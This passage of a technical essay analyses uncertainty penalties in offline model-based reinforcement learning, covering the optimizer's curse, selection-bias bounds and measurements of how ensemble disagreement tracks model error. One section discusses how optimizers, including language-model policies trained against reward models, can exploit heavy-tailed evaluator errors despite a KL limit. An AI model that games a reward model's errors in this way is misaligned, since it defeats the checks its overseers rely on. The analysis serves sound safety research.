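Online learners sometimes use the same effect on purpose. Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add several random draws of noise to each estimated reward and take the largest, so the value estimates are almost certainly too high. This leads the learner to try actions it has little data on. They also warn that with neural networks an optimistic learner can keep favoring the least accurate models, which makes much of the experience it collects useless. An offline learner also tends to favor inaccurate models, but it can't collect new data to correct the error.

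### When some plans really are better

Real plans differ in value, and a large enough advantage outweighs the errors. Suppose one plan is better than 1,000 others by Δ, and all have the same uncertainty s. Every plan then pays the same penalty λs, so λ has no influence on which one wins. The better plan wins if

Δ/s > (largest Z among the others) − (its own Z)

With independent normal errors, it wins about half the time if its advantage Δ is 3.2s and 95% of the time if Δ is 5s. With the rescaled t distribution, it needs an advantage of about 7s to win half the time and 16s to win 95% of the time.

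The multiplier matters only when the plans have different uncertainties. At λ = 2, the leaning gait's penalized score is 2.86, so an upright gait with no penalty must actually exceed 2.86 metres per second to beat it, even though the leaning gait ends in a fall. In general, a bad plan beats a familiar one with no error if the bad plan's error exceeds its penalty by more than the familiar plan's real advantage.

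The gain from a longer search also depends on the tail of the error distribution. Suppose the true values of a million plans are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's errors are independent of them with the same standard deviation. If the errors are normal too, the winner's predicted value is about 6.9 above the average plan's, and half of this advantage is real. If the errors follow the rescaled t, the search selects almost entirely for large errors, so the winner's error is typically around 60, while its true value is on average less than 0.1 above that of a plan picked at random.

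Neufeld and colleagues also ran a simulation in which one candidate had a true value of 4 and all the others 0, with measurement errors of standard deviation 1. The ordinary 90% interval contained the winner's true value in 85.2% of datasets, but coverage depended on which candidate won. It was 93.6% when the best candidate won and zero in the roughly 9% of datasets where another did, because a candidate worth 0 can beat one worth 4 only through an error much larger than the interval allows for.

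Widening the intervals to cover all the candidates at once (the Bonferroni correction) raised overall coverage to 98.3%, but coverage was still only 81.1% when the wrong candidate won. A penalty with good selected coverage overall can therefore fail when the optimizer has chosen badly. For this reason, Neufeld and colleagues argue for a stricter standard, under which coverage must hold separately for each possible winner. They concede that meeting this standard can make the intervals almost uninformative.

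### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts encountered the same problem when they ranked investments by estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, assume conditionally unbiased estimates, meaning that each alternative's estimate would equal its true value on average over many repetitions of the analysis. They show that the chosen alternative's true value is still lower, on average, than its estimate.

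To prove this, let j be the alternative with the highest true value. The chosen alternative's estimate is at least as high as j's estimate, because otherwise the analyst would have chosen j. On average, j's estimate equals j's true value, which is at least as high as the true value of whatever the analyst chose. So the chosen alternative's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher if the analyst sometimes picks a worse alternative than j.

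For three alternatives of equal true value whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the average disappointment is 0.85. With 30 alternatives it is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online summary of the article. The next table shows how the disappointment shrinks as the true values of three alternatives move apart. Its figures come from Smith and Winkler (2007), which corrects a simulation error that made the article understate the disappointment.

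| Gap between true values, in standard deviations | Chance of choosing the best | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

### The Bayesian reply

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the true values as uncertain and replace each raw estimate with its posterior mean, the average true value given the evidence and a prior distribution. If the posterior means are correct, selection adds no bias. Fixing all the data the optimizer uses also fixes its choice, so the average true value of the chosen plan, given those data, is exactly the posterior mean the optimizer used for it. This holds for any number of candidates and any error distribution with a finite mean.

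With a correct posterior, a planner that maximizes expected return would not need the penalty. It could set λ to 0 and choose the plan with the highest posterior mean return. The leaning gait would get a low estimate from the start, because the posterior would include the chance that the walker falls.

The reply depends on the strong assumption that, for every plan the optimizer might choose, the estimate equals the plan's average true value given all the data that influence the choice. This average must be taken over the worlds the user might be in, weighted by how often they actually occur, so both the prior and the calculation must be right.

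A prior that is too wide leaves part of the bias in place. Suppose 1,000 plans have true values with a standard deviation of 1, and their estimates have normal errors with the same standard deviation. The winner's raw estimate is too high by 2.3 on average. The correct posterior mean moves every estimate halfway to the overall average, which removes the bias. If the prior instead assumes that the true values have a standard deviation of 2, the estimates move only a fifth of the way, and the winner's is still too high by 1.4 on average. The same plan wins in both cases because each adjustment shrinks all the estimates by a single factor.

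A hierarchical analysis can avoid guessing the prior by estimating it from the alternatives as a group. Smith and Winkler use this approach, as does an independent article published a year later, whose author compares the two in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). The approach works best when the alternatives resemble one another and the analyst knows how large the errors are. A planner can learn the size of the errors from recorded transitions for ordinary gaits, but not for gaits missing from the recordings.

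Calibration on typical states doesn't establish the premise. A model is calibrated on the behaviour data if the recorded transitions for which it predicts a given speed have that speed on average. Suppose the walker sometimes runs in the data, and the model predicts 3 metres per second for a set of transitions. In 99% of them the walker runs upright at 3.02 metres per second, and in 1% it leans and moves at 1. The average true speed is 2.9998, so the model is almost perfectly calibrated for this prediction. But if it rates the lean even slightly higher than the upright run, the optimizer chooses the lean and gets a speed of 1. This can happen because calibration constrains only the average over postures, and the optimizer can pick a single one. Calibration also doesn't constrain the model's error on postures that never occur in the data.

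An ensemble's average prediction is close to a correct posterior mean if the true dynamics is like one more draw from the distribution that produced the networks. The earlier calculation of chance agreement relied on this generous assumption, and any further error that the networks share violates it. Even when the assumption holds, averaging a small ensemble reduces the optimizer's curse but does not remove it. If the networks' predictions have standard deviation τ, the average of five has standard deviation 0.45τ. Choosing the best of 1,000 equally good plans by that average gives an expected disappointment of about 1.4τ, compared with 3.2τ for a single network.

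### A bound for a finite search

If the errors are sub-Gaussian, there is a simple limit on how much a search can overrate its choice. Let z₁, …, z_K be the errors of K candidates, and suppose that for some v and every number a, the average of e^(az) is at most e^(a²v/2) for each of them. (A normal error with mean zero and variance v meets this condition exactly.) Afrin and Shihab show that the expected overstatement of the selected candidate is at most

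√(2v log K)

where log is the natural logarithm. For any positive a, e raised to a times the largest error is at most the sum of e^(az) over all the candidates, and the average of this sum is at most K·e^(a²v/2). Taking logarithms, with Jensen's inequality for the average, shows that the expected largest error is at most (log K)/a + av/2. The smallest value of this expression, at a = √(2 log K / v), is the bound. The selected candidate's error can't exceed the largest error, whichever candidate wins.

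The bound is 3.7 standard deviations for 1,000 candidates and 5.3 for a million. Independent normal errors reach 3.2 and 4.9. The bound doesn't require independence, so it also holds for candidates that resemble one another. With probability at least 1 − δ, the overstatement is at most √(2v log(K/δ)), or 4.5 standard deviations for 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05. If the error ratio is sub-Gaussian with v = 1, a λ of 4.5 covers all 1,000 candidates at once with probability at least 95%.

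Afrin and Shihab also bound the regret, which is how much worse the selected candidate is than the best one. This bound is twice as large, 2√(2v log K), because the winner's error may be very high while the best candidate's is very low. In their simulations with normal errors, the average regret was at most 12% of this bound. The candidates' true qualities had a standard deviation of 1, equal to that of each evaluator's error, so real differences in quality often decided the winner.

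The proof fails for heavy-tailed errors, because the average of e^(az) is then infinite for every positive a. Knowing the variance doesn't rule this out. Afrin and Shihab therefore derive another bound, which replaces the sub-Gaussian assumption with a known range for the scores and an upper limit on the error variance, estimated from data. This bound held on school mathematics problems, but it was useless because they estimated a variance of about 0.017 from only 80 pairs of answers, which made the allowance for sampling error about 0.61. They calculate that a useful allowance would need about 100,000 pairs.

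### Why gradient training has no clear K

The bound applies directly to a planner that samples 1,000 action sequences and keeps the best one. MOPO instead trains a policy network by gradient steps, so there is no list of candidates to count. Counting every possible setting of the network's weights would give a valid bound, but one too loose to be useful. With 100,000 weights of 32 bits each, log K is about 2.2 million and the bound is about 2,100 standard deviations.

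The bound doesn't apply to a count of gradient steps, because each step moves the policy in the direction that raises its predicted return and so depends on the model's errors near the current policy. Afrin and Shihab extend their result to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if each new candidate's error is still sub-Gaussian with mean zero, given the search history. They say that this need not hold when a policy trains against the evaluator.

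A gradient can find errors much faster than sampling can. Suppose a plan is a unit vector a in 100 dimensions. All plans are equally good, but the model overrates plan a by g·a, where the components of g are independent normal errors with standard deviation s. Any plan picked in advance has an error with standard deviation s. The gradient of the predicted value is g, so a single large gradient step moves the plan to the direction of g, where the error is the length of g, about 10s. By the bound, sampling would need at least 10²¹ random plans to reach the same error on average.

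A more general result replaces the number of candidates with a measure of how strongly the choice depends on the errors. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, consider a data analyst who computes many estimates and reports one. If each estimate is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, the average bias of the reported one is at most

σ√(2I)

where I is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero if the two are independent. An analyst who decides in advance what to report has I = 0 and no bias. One who reports the highest of K equally good estimates has I = log K, which gives the same bound as before. One who picks at random among the top 10 of 1,000 has I = log 100, which lowers the bound from 3.7σ to 3.0σ. If one candidate is so much better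 that it nearly always wins, I is close to zero, however many others there are.

This result fits the planner better, because a policy can depend on the model's errors without being chosen from a list. But the mutual information I describes how the choice would vary across new datasets, and an offline learner has only one dataset. For a deterministic search over continuous parameters, I is infinite unless one rounds the parameters. The result therefore explains why a search that depends less on the model's errors is safer, but it doesn't give a usable λ for a trained policy.

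### Limiting divergence from a reference policy

Another way to restrict the search is to keep the policy close to a reference policy whose behaviour resembles the data, as the KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback does. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two distributions P and Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence of P from Q is zero if the two are the same and large if P often produces outcomes that are very rare under Q. If the reference policy rarely meets large errors, one might expect a policy with a small divergence from it to meet few of them too.

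Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this is not enough when the errors are heavy-tailed. Their first theorem states that for any heavy-tailed distribution Q with a finite mean, any number M and any ε > 0, there is a distribution P with a mean above M and KL(P‖Q) below ε. The proof constructs P by raising the total probability of outcomes above a high threshold t to c/t, for a constant c. These outcomes are all larger than t, so they add at least about c to the mean. As t grows, P changes a smaller share of outcomes, and the divergence shrinks to zero.

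The next table gives the calculation for errors that follow the rescaled t distribution under the reference policy. In every row, the new policy's average error is about 10 standard deviations higher than the reference policy's. The last column shows √(2d), the largest increase that the same divergence d allows if the errors are normal.

| Threshold t, in standard deviations | Share of outcomes above t under the new policy | KL divergence | Largest increase with normal errors |
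|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| 100,000 | 0.007% | 0.0017 | 0.058 |
| 10 million | 0.00007% | 0.00002 | 0.007 |

The policy in the last row behaves like the reference policy in all but about one case in 1.5 million, but those cases determine its average score. Held-out tests on typical behaviour would show almost no difference between the two policies.

The second theorem shows that for light-tailed errors, by contrast, a limit on the divergence also limits the increase in the mean error, which goes to zero as the divergence does. A third theorem extends the heavy-tailed result from distributions to policies when transitions are deterministic and the return depends only on the final state. A language model fits this description because it writes one token at a time and the reward model scores the finished text. A fourth theorem shows that if error and true quality are independent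 and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises expected quality without limit.

The failure isn't limited to KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also analyse an optimizer that keeps only outcomes whose score exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of true quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average true quality of the outcomes it keeps falls back to that of a random outcome as the threshold rises.

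These results concern which policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that in ordinary training with a fixed KL weight, the reward and the divergence will more likely both grow. They expect worse results when the trainer caps the divergence or adjusts the weight to hold it at a target, because making a rare exploit more extreme then raises the score without increasing the divergence.

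A limit on divergence is also more useful when the errors can't be arbitrarily large. The model's error for the leaning walker is 2 metres per second, and the lean appears in one of 10,000 recorded transitions. If the new policy's distribution of postures may differ from the data by a KL divergence of at most 0.1, the policy can lean at most about 2.3% of the time, which adds less than 0.05 metres per second to its predicted speed. The lean is then unlikely to determine which policy the planner chooses, though even brief leaning may end in a fall.

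Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha, have heavy tails. The small model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences were close to normal. Starling's scores were also close to normal for 16,000 sequences from a chat model, but they were ambiguous for random sequences. A direct search for high-scoring sequences also found little to exploit. A policy that produced the best of them 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

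This evidence is only partly reassuring, because the experiment measured the models' rewards and not their errors, which can't be observed without knowing each answer's true quality. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed reward strongly suggests a light-tailed error, since heavy tails in error and quality would rarely cancel out. But there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a sample of 30,000 contains few of the extreme scores that an optimizer searches for.

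The positive results for light-tailed error also assume that error and true quality are independent. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which they are not. True quality is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 if quality lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has a light tail, yet the outcomes with the highest scores have an average true quality of zero. The extreme scores come from mediocre outcomes because only these have errors. Model errors in offline reinforcement learning can have the same structure if the model predicts good, well-recorded gaits accurately but makes large errors on unfamiliar gaits that are no better than average.

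## How well disagreement tracks error where optimizers go

In that counterexample the model is wrong only about mediocre outcomes, so a planner could still avoid them if the penalty were large there. Whether ensemble disagreement is large where a model is badly wrong has to be measured. In a simulator, researchers can compute the true next state for any state and action, and with a real robot they can test on recordings kept out of training. Studies that compare penalties with errors test different properties, and a penalty can have one without the others.

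### Ranking, scale and the largest errors

A penalty ranks errors well if larger penalties usually go with larger errors. Its scale is right if multiplying it by a single constant λ makes it about as large as the typical error everywhere. It catches the largest errors if the transitions where the model is most wrong get correspondingly large penalties.

Suppose a model's errors at five transitions are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 8. The next table compares three possible penalties. Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree, is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

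| Penalty | Values at the five transitions | Rank correlation with error | λ needed to cover all five errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.8 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 1 | 16 |
| C | 0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 8 | 0.3 | 2 |

Penalty A is a tenth of the error at every transition, so λ = 10 corrects it exactly. Penalty B equals the error at four transitions, but covering the fifth takes λ = 16, which makes the penalty at the other four 16 times their error. Penalty C ranks the small errors badly but covers every error at λ = 2. A and B both have perfect rank correlation with the error and C has a poor one, although C is the safest of the three at a moderate λ.

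### Ranking errors on exploited models

Lu and colleagues ran the original experiment on HalfCheetah and Hopper. They first trained ensembles on one D4RL dataset and tested them on datasets that other policies had collected in the same task. This measures how well a penalty ranks model errors on unfamiliar data, but not on data that an optimizer reached by exploiting those errors.

Their second experiment adds the optimizer. They trained policies inside the model with no penalty, using four random seeds, and compared each policy's predicted return with its true one. They kept the five policies whose returns the model overestimated most, ran them in the model and recorded every penalty at each step. Then they loaded each imagined state and action into MuJoCo, which computed the true next state. They measured error as the mean squared difference between the predicted and true next states.

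The table gives the rank correlation between penalty and error, averaged over all datasets and 12 seeds.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other policies' data | HalfCheetah, exploitative rollouts | Hopper, other policies' data | Hopper, exploitative rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Largest pairwise difference (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
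| Largest learned standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

On Hopper, the four main penalties rank errors about as well on exploitative rollouts as on other policies' data. On HalfCheetah, the rank correlation between penalty and error drops by 0.20 to 0.22 for all four. If penalty and error follow a joint normal distribution after suitable rescaling, a rank correlation of 0.82 means that the transition with the larger penalty also has the larger error in about 81% of random pairs. At 0.61 the share is about 72%, and chance gives 50%. The four formulas summarize the same networks in different ways, so their similar drops suggest that the networks hold less information about their own errors at the exploited states. Lu and colleagues conclude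 that penalties still need work to detect the errors that arise in practice.

Adding networks did not reliably help. The best ensemble size varied with the task, the dataset and the penalty, and in some settings larger ensembles ranked errors worse.

The replay method has two weaknesses. Some imagined states may be physically impossible, and Lu and colleagues had to clip extreme values before the simulator would accept them. It also measures errors in the next state, while Yu and colleagues' guarantee concerns lost return. Lu and colleagues note that nobody knows whether the two are linearly related, which is one reason they prefer rank correlation.

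### Ranking errors far from the training data

The HalfCheetah result raises the question of how quickly the ranking deteriorates as a planner leaves familiar data. Vakalis (2026) measured this in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, using another simulated running cheetah and models that predict features of camera images instead of joint angles. Five predictors with different random initial weights share one pretrained image network, and their disagreement is the uncertainty estimate. The error is the distance between the predicted features and the features of the images the simulator produces after the same actions.

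The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 with actions from a policy trained for the task and 0.027 (95% interval −0.029 to 0.080) with random actions. In a further experiment, Vakalis separately varied how unusual the starting situation and the actions were, and the ranking got worse as either became more unusual.

Even if disagreement and error have zero correlation among random actions, disagreement could still be higher for random actions as a group, and a penalty could then discourage a planner from entering that region. Inside the region, the penalty would not help the planner choose the plan with the smallest error. An optimizer also would not choose random actions.

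Vakalis found that disagreement still tracked error better than the alternatives tested. In two other families of models, its rank correlations with error were 0.776 and 0.417, compared with 0.521 and 0.140 for distance from the training data, a common alternative. Averaging the two signals raised the correlation by 0.024 in the first family, but the same formula lowered it by 0.020 and 0.028 in the other two. The experiments used one task and did not measure whether the size of the disagreement matched the size of the error.

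How well disagreement tracks error also depends on how a study defines error. Vakalis also tested how well three checkpoints of one model predicted the effect of changing an action. The predicted changes in image features pointed in nearly the right direction overall, with a cosine similarity to the true changes of 0.85 to 0.89. But the part of the predicted change that determines the cheetah's speed was almost perpendicular to the true effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. As a result, the checkpoints predicted the change in speed worse than a guess of no change would have. A penalty could therefore rank feature errors well without being informative about the errors that affect reward.

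### Ranking whole rollouts and single moments

The most detailed measurements are for RWM-U, a version of the Robotic World Model with an uncertainty estimate. In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) put five prediction heads on one recurrent network and trained policies offline with a penalty on disagreement between the heads. They plot disagreement beside prediction error during a rollout on the robot ANYmal D and report that the two follow the same trend, so the plot supports a claim about how disagreement ranks errors. The policies also worked on two real robots.

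*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) rebuilt the dynamics model and tested the released one on its recordings. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90 at 100 steps, but this is useful only if simpler signals do worse. One such signal is the number of steps since the rollout began, because errors grow with time. Disagreement ranked errors better than this count at every horizon from 8 steps on. Another is the size of the state change the model predicts. At 100 steps, the linear correlation with error was 0.68 for disagreement and 0.40 for predicted change. Over 368 steps, disagreement's lead in linear correlation was smaller, and 20 recorded trajectories were too few to establish it.

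Part of the correlation comes from differences between entire rollouts. Over 368 steps, the linear correlation between disagreement and error was 0.61. Averaging both over each trajectory raised it to 0.88, while removing each trajectory's average and each time step's average lowered it to 0.42. Disagreement therefore identified rollouts with large errors better than it identified the steps with large errors within a rollout. This suits a planner that compares whole plans. However, the trajectories all came from one policy walking on flat ground and differed far less than the plans an optimizer might consider.

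### One multiplier for all horizons

The released model's disagreement is too small at the first step as well as at 100 steps. At the first step, only 16% of errors were smaller than the disagreement, instead of the expected 68%. To correct this, Singh fitted multipliers for the disagreement on nine of the ten recorded episodes and measured coverage on the tenth, repeating this for each episode. One version applied the one-step multiplier at every horizon, and the other fitted a separate multiplier for each horizon. Coverage is the share of all errors up to a given horizon that are no larger than the stated number of multiplied disagreements.

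| Steps ahead | Multiplier needed | Coverage within 1, no multiplier | Within 1, one multiplier for all horizons | Within 1, separate multipliers | Within 2, separate multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3–6.8 | 16% | 69% | 69% | 86% |
| 8 | 10.4–12.4 | 10% | 51% | 68% | 85% |
| 32 | 16.4–18.8 | 7% | 37% | 68% | 85% |
| 100 | 28.9–31.9 | 5% | 27% | 68% | 84% |
| 368 | 40.3–43.0 | 4% | 21% | 68% | 84% |

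An offline learner sets a single λ, and a λ that fits the first step is much too small for errors that have built up over 100 steps. Singh points out that this comparison is partly unfair, because MOPO's theory requires the penalty to cover only the error made at each step. By that standard, the first row is the relevant one, and a λ about 6.6 times larger would correct the typical error.

The five heads disagree too little partly because they share 89% of their parameters. When Singh trained five separate models, coverage on held-out recordings at 100 steps was 15%, compared with 8% for five heads on a shared network. Part of that gain came from smaller errors rather than more disagreement. The released code also gives every head the average prediction as its next input, which keeps the heads from drifting apart. Letting each head continue from its own predictions raised the released model's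 coverage at 100 steps from 5% to 33%.

The correction also depends on the model. When Singh applied multipliers fitted on one model to another, coverage clearly changed by more than ten percentage points in 52 of 72 comparisons. On episodes outside a model's training data, even its own multipliers brought only 72 of 180 measurements near the target, although the average of all 180 was close to it. So a user who retrains the dynamics model on more data can't assume that the old λ means the same thing. No file records which episodes the released model was trained on. It may have seen all ten, so its table may look better than it would on new recordings.

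### Normal errors in the value estimate

Like SAC-N, some model-based methods penalize the estimated value instead of each reward. *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (Jeong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents CBOP, which estimates the value of an action several times. Each estimate runs the dynamics model for a different number of steps, then uses a value network to predict the remaining return. CBOP treats the estimates as normally distributed measurements of one unknown value, gives more weight to those with less spread across the ensembles, and trains on the combined mean minus a multiple of the combined standard deviation.

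On Hopper's random dataset, value estimates diverged when CBOP used the mean alone, but subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation kept them from diverging. The ensemble's spread was therefore large enough to prevent runaway overestimation in that run, though this doesn't establish how often the true value lies below the lower bound.

Jeong and colleagues justify the normal distribution with the central limit theorem, because a return is a sum of many rewards. They note that a Student t would also fit their framework. The theorem applies to a sum of many small, weakly dependent contributions. A model that fails to predict a fall also gets every later reward wrong, so its errors are strongly dependent and their sum need not be close to normal.

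CBOP also treats the estimates as independent given the true value, although they share the same model and often the same early steps. With 11 estimates of equal spread, shared error can make the combined standard deviation too small by a factor of up to √11, or about 3.3.

### Detecting the largest errors

How well a penalty ranks errors on average matters less to a planner than whether the penalty is large at the rare transitions where the model fails badly. Lu and colleagues observed that errors in a single imagined rollout tend to come in spikes, after which the predictions can become accurate again. They therefore tested each penalty as a spike detector, labelling the largest 10%, 5% or 1% of errors in the exploitative rollouts as spikes and measuring how well the penalty separated them from the rest.

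The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random event has a higher penalty than a random non-event. Average precision asks what share of the transitions with the highest penalties really are events, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. A penalty unrelated to error has an AUC of 0.5 and an average precision equal to the share of events. For the ensemble standard deviation, the results over both tasks were:

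| Errors labelled as events | AUC | Average precision | Average precision of a random penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 10% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Largest 5% | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Largest 1% | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The last row can combine an excellent AUC with a low average precision because precision depends heavily on how rare events are and AUC does not. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transitions are events, and the penalties of events and of other transitions follow two normal distributions with the same spread, far enough apart to give an AUC of 0.93. A threshold that catches half the events also flags 1.8% of the other 9,900 transitions. It therefore flags 183 ordinary transitions along with 50 events, and only 21% of the flags are correct. To catch 90 events, it would have to flag about 2,100 ordinary transitions. The average precision of this detector is about 0.30, close to the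 measured 0.25.

Low precision makes a planner give up good plans, and missed events expose it to large errors. In the same illustration, a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary transitions misses 33 of the 100 events. The missed events receive normal-looking penalties, although they are among the worst errors in the dataset.

Lu and colleagues also found that the penalties detect distance from the training data, measured to the nearest recorded state and action, less well than they detect model error. For the top 10%, the ensemble standard deviation had an AUC of 0.79 for distance and 0.90 for error. In one Hopper rollout, the model was wrong at a point close to the data and right at another far from it. This favours ensembles, because a penalty on distance alone would rule out places where the model extrapolates correctly and a policy could benefit.

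### The shape of the penalty's distribution

Two penalties can order transitions almost identically and still differ greatly in how they treat the extremes. Lu and colleagues measured this with skew, which is positive when the long tail lies on the high side, and kurtosis, which is higher when more of the variation comes from extreme values. Their table includes kurtosis values below 1, which are possible only if they subtract the normal distribution's value of 3, so a normal distribution scores 0 on both measures here. The values for the exploitative rollouts, with seven networks, are:

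| Penalty | HalfCheetah skew | HalfCheetah kurtosis | Hopper skew | Hopper kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest learned standard deviation | 0.67 | 0.92 | 1.87 | 2.86 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 1.66 | 3.08 | 2.57 | 7.47 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 1.66 | 3.18 | 2.74 | 9.06 |
| Ensemble variance | 2.61 | 8.80 | 4.52 | 25.4 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 5.10 | 37.9 | 14.4 | 252 |
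| Divergence of one network from the rest | 1.84 | 4.60 | 4.01 | 28.1 |

For the first four penalties, both measures are higher on exploitative rollouts than on other policies' data. The penalties are therefore more extreme on these rollouts, as they should be if the errors are also more extreme.

A transition with ten times the usual ensemble standard deviation has a hundred times the usual variance, so if λ makes the two penalties equal at an ordinary transition, the variance penalty is ten times larger at the unusual one. Which penalty is better depends on how fast errors grow, and rank correlation hardly distinguishes the two. When Lu and colleagues tuned the algorithm, the variance penalty never did well on Hopper but gave significant gains on HalfCheetah. They infer that the shape of a penalty's distribution may matter as much as its calibration and suggest adding parameters that adjust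 the shape. MOPO's penalty has the lowest skew and kurtosis of the six because its large values bunch together near its maximum, so it only weakly distinguishes bad errors from disastrous ones.

These figures describe only the distribution of the penalty u. The error ratio also depends on the size of the errors at the same transitions. If the largest errors are 100 times the usual error and the penalties there are only 10 times the usual penalty, the error ratio there is 10 times its usual value, but the kurtosis of u doesn't show this.

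Singh comes closer to measuring the tail of the ratio. With separate multipliers, the correct share of errors lies within one unit of the multiplied disagreement, but only 84% to 86% lie within two, compared with 95% for a normal distribution. If scaled to match at one unit, a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom would have 90% within two, and a Cauchy distribution would have 83%. The measured ratio therefore falls off more slowly than that t distribution between one and two units.

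The measurement pools 45 quantities in the robot's state, and differences among them could alone produce long tails in the pooled ratio. But one λ has to serve all 45, so the pooled ratio is the relevant one. Two units is also far short of the part of the tail that determines which plan an optimizer picks, so extending the Cauchy comparison to 10 or 100 units would be a guess.

### Policies trained against the penalty

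The studies differ in which property they tested and where:

| Study | Ranking | Scale | Largest errors | Where it compared penalty with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, as a detection problem | Other policies' data, and rollouts of policies trained without a penalty |
| Li and colleagues | Yes, from a plot | No | No | Predicted robot trajectories |
| Singh | Yes | Yes | In part, out to two units | Recorded walking from one policy |
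| Vakalis | Yes | No | No | Actions from a task policy and random actions |

None of these papers estimates the tail of the error ratio at the points an optimizer chooses. Lu and colleagues come closest, because an optimizer produced their exploitative policies. Their replays pair a penalty with a true error at every step, which is enough to compute the ratio, but they report correlations and detection scores, which don't depend on the penalty's scale.

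Even that ratio would describe policies trained without a penalty. Training against the penalty is what favors errors that it misses. In the detection example, suppose the penalty keeps the optimizer away from every flagged transition. The share of events among the remaining transitions falls from 1% to 0.35%, but the 33 remaining events all have ordinary penalties, and an optimizer needs to find only one of them. The correlation between penalty and error is also likely to be weaker among the remaining transitions, because the cases in which both were large are gone. The correlation of 0.61 on HalfCheetah therefore probably overstates the correlation for a policy trained with the penalty.

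Extending the experiment to such policies would be straightforward in a simulator. One would train with the penalty, replay the imagined rollouts, divide each error by its penalty and report the upper quantiles of the ratio. However, each training run tests only one optimized policy, no matter how many transitions are replayed. If the penalty fails to cover the chosen policy's error in one run out of twenty, it takes 59 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

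## What good benchmark scores show about the assumption

Penalized planners mostly do well in the true environment, which would be unlikely if penalties often failed on the plans that an optimizer chooses. In the D4RL results of Yu and colleagues, MOPO averages 36.7 over twelve datasets, while MBPO, the unpenalized online method it adapts, averages 23.5. MOPO scores higher on eleven of the twelve. Li and colleagues found a similar benefit with the robot ANYmal D. When the penalty weight λ was 0.5 or less, policies earned high rewards in the learned model by exploiting its errors, whereas a better-chosen λ produced policies that also worked outside the model.

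Good benchmark scores are evidence that rare or shared model errors do not determine which plan the planner selects. The strength of that evidence depends on what else raises the scores.

### A penalty computed from the true error

The most direct evidence is an ablation in which Yu and colleagues replaced MOPO's penalty with several others, including λ times the true prediction error, which they could compute from the simulator. They also built two tasks that a policy can solve only by going beyond the data. In halfcheetah-jump, the data come from a simulated cheetah learning to run, and new rewards add 15 times the body's gain in height. In ant-angle, a four-legged body that learned to run straight ahead has to run at an angle of 30 degrees.

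The table gives average raw returns over six training runs, with standard deviations.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah medium-replay | Halfcheetah-jump | Ant-angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| Largest learned standard deviation (MOPO) | 6,406 ± 35 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| True model error | 6,984 ± 148 | 3,819 ± 136 | not available |

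MOPO's return on halfcheetah-jump is more than double the 1,809 of the best episode in the data. Without a penalty, returns vary so much between runs that six runs give only weak evidence of a difference between the average returns with and without it (a t-test gives p ≈ 0.08). The penalty much more clearly reduces this variation, because it removes the disastrous runs. On ant-angle, the difference in averages is clear too.

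The near tie with the true-error penalty supports the method. If transitions like the leaning gait, where the error is large and the heuristic penalty is small, had determined which policy won, the true-error penalty should have scored far higher. It scored 198 lower than MOPO on halfcheetah-jump, so any errors the heuristic missed did not visibly lower MOPO's score.

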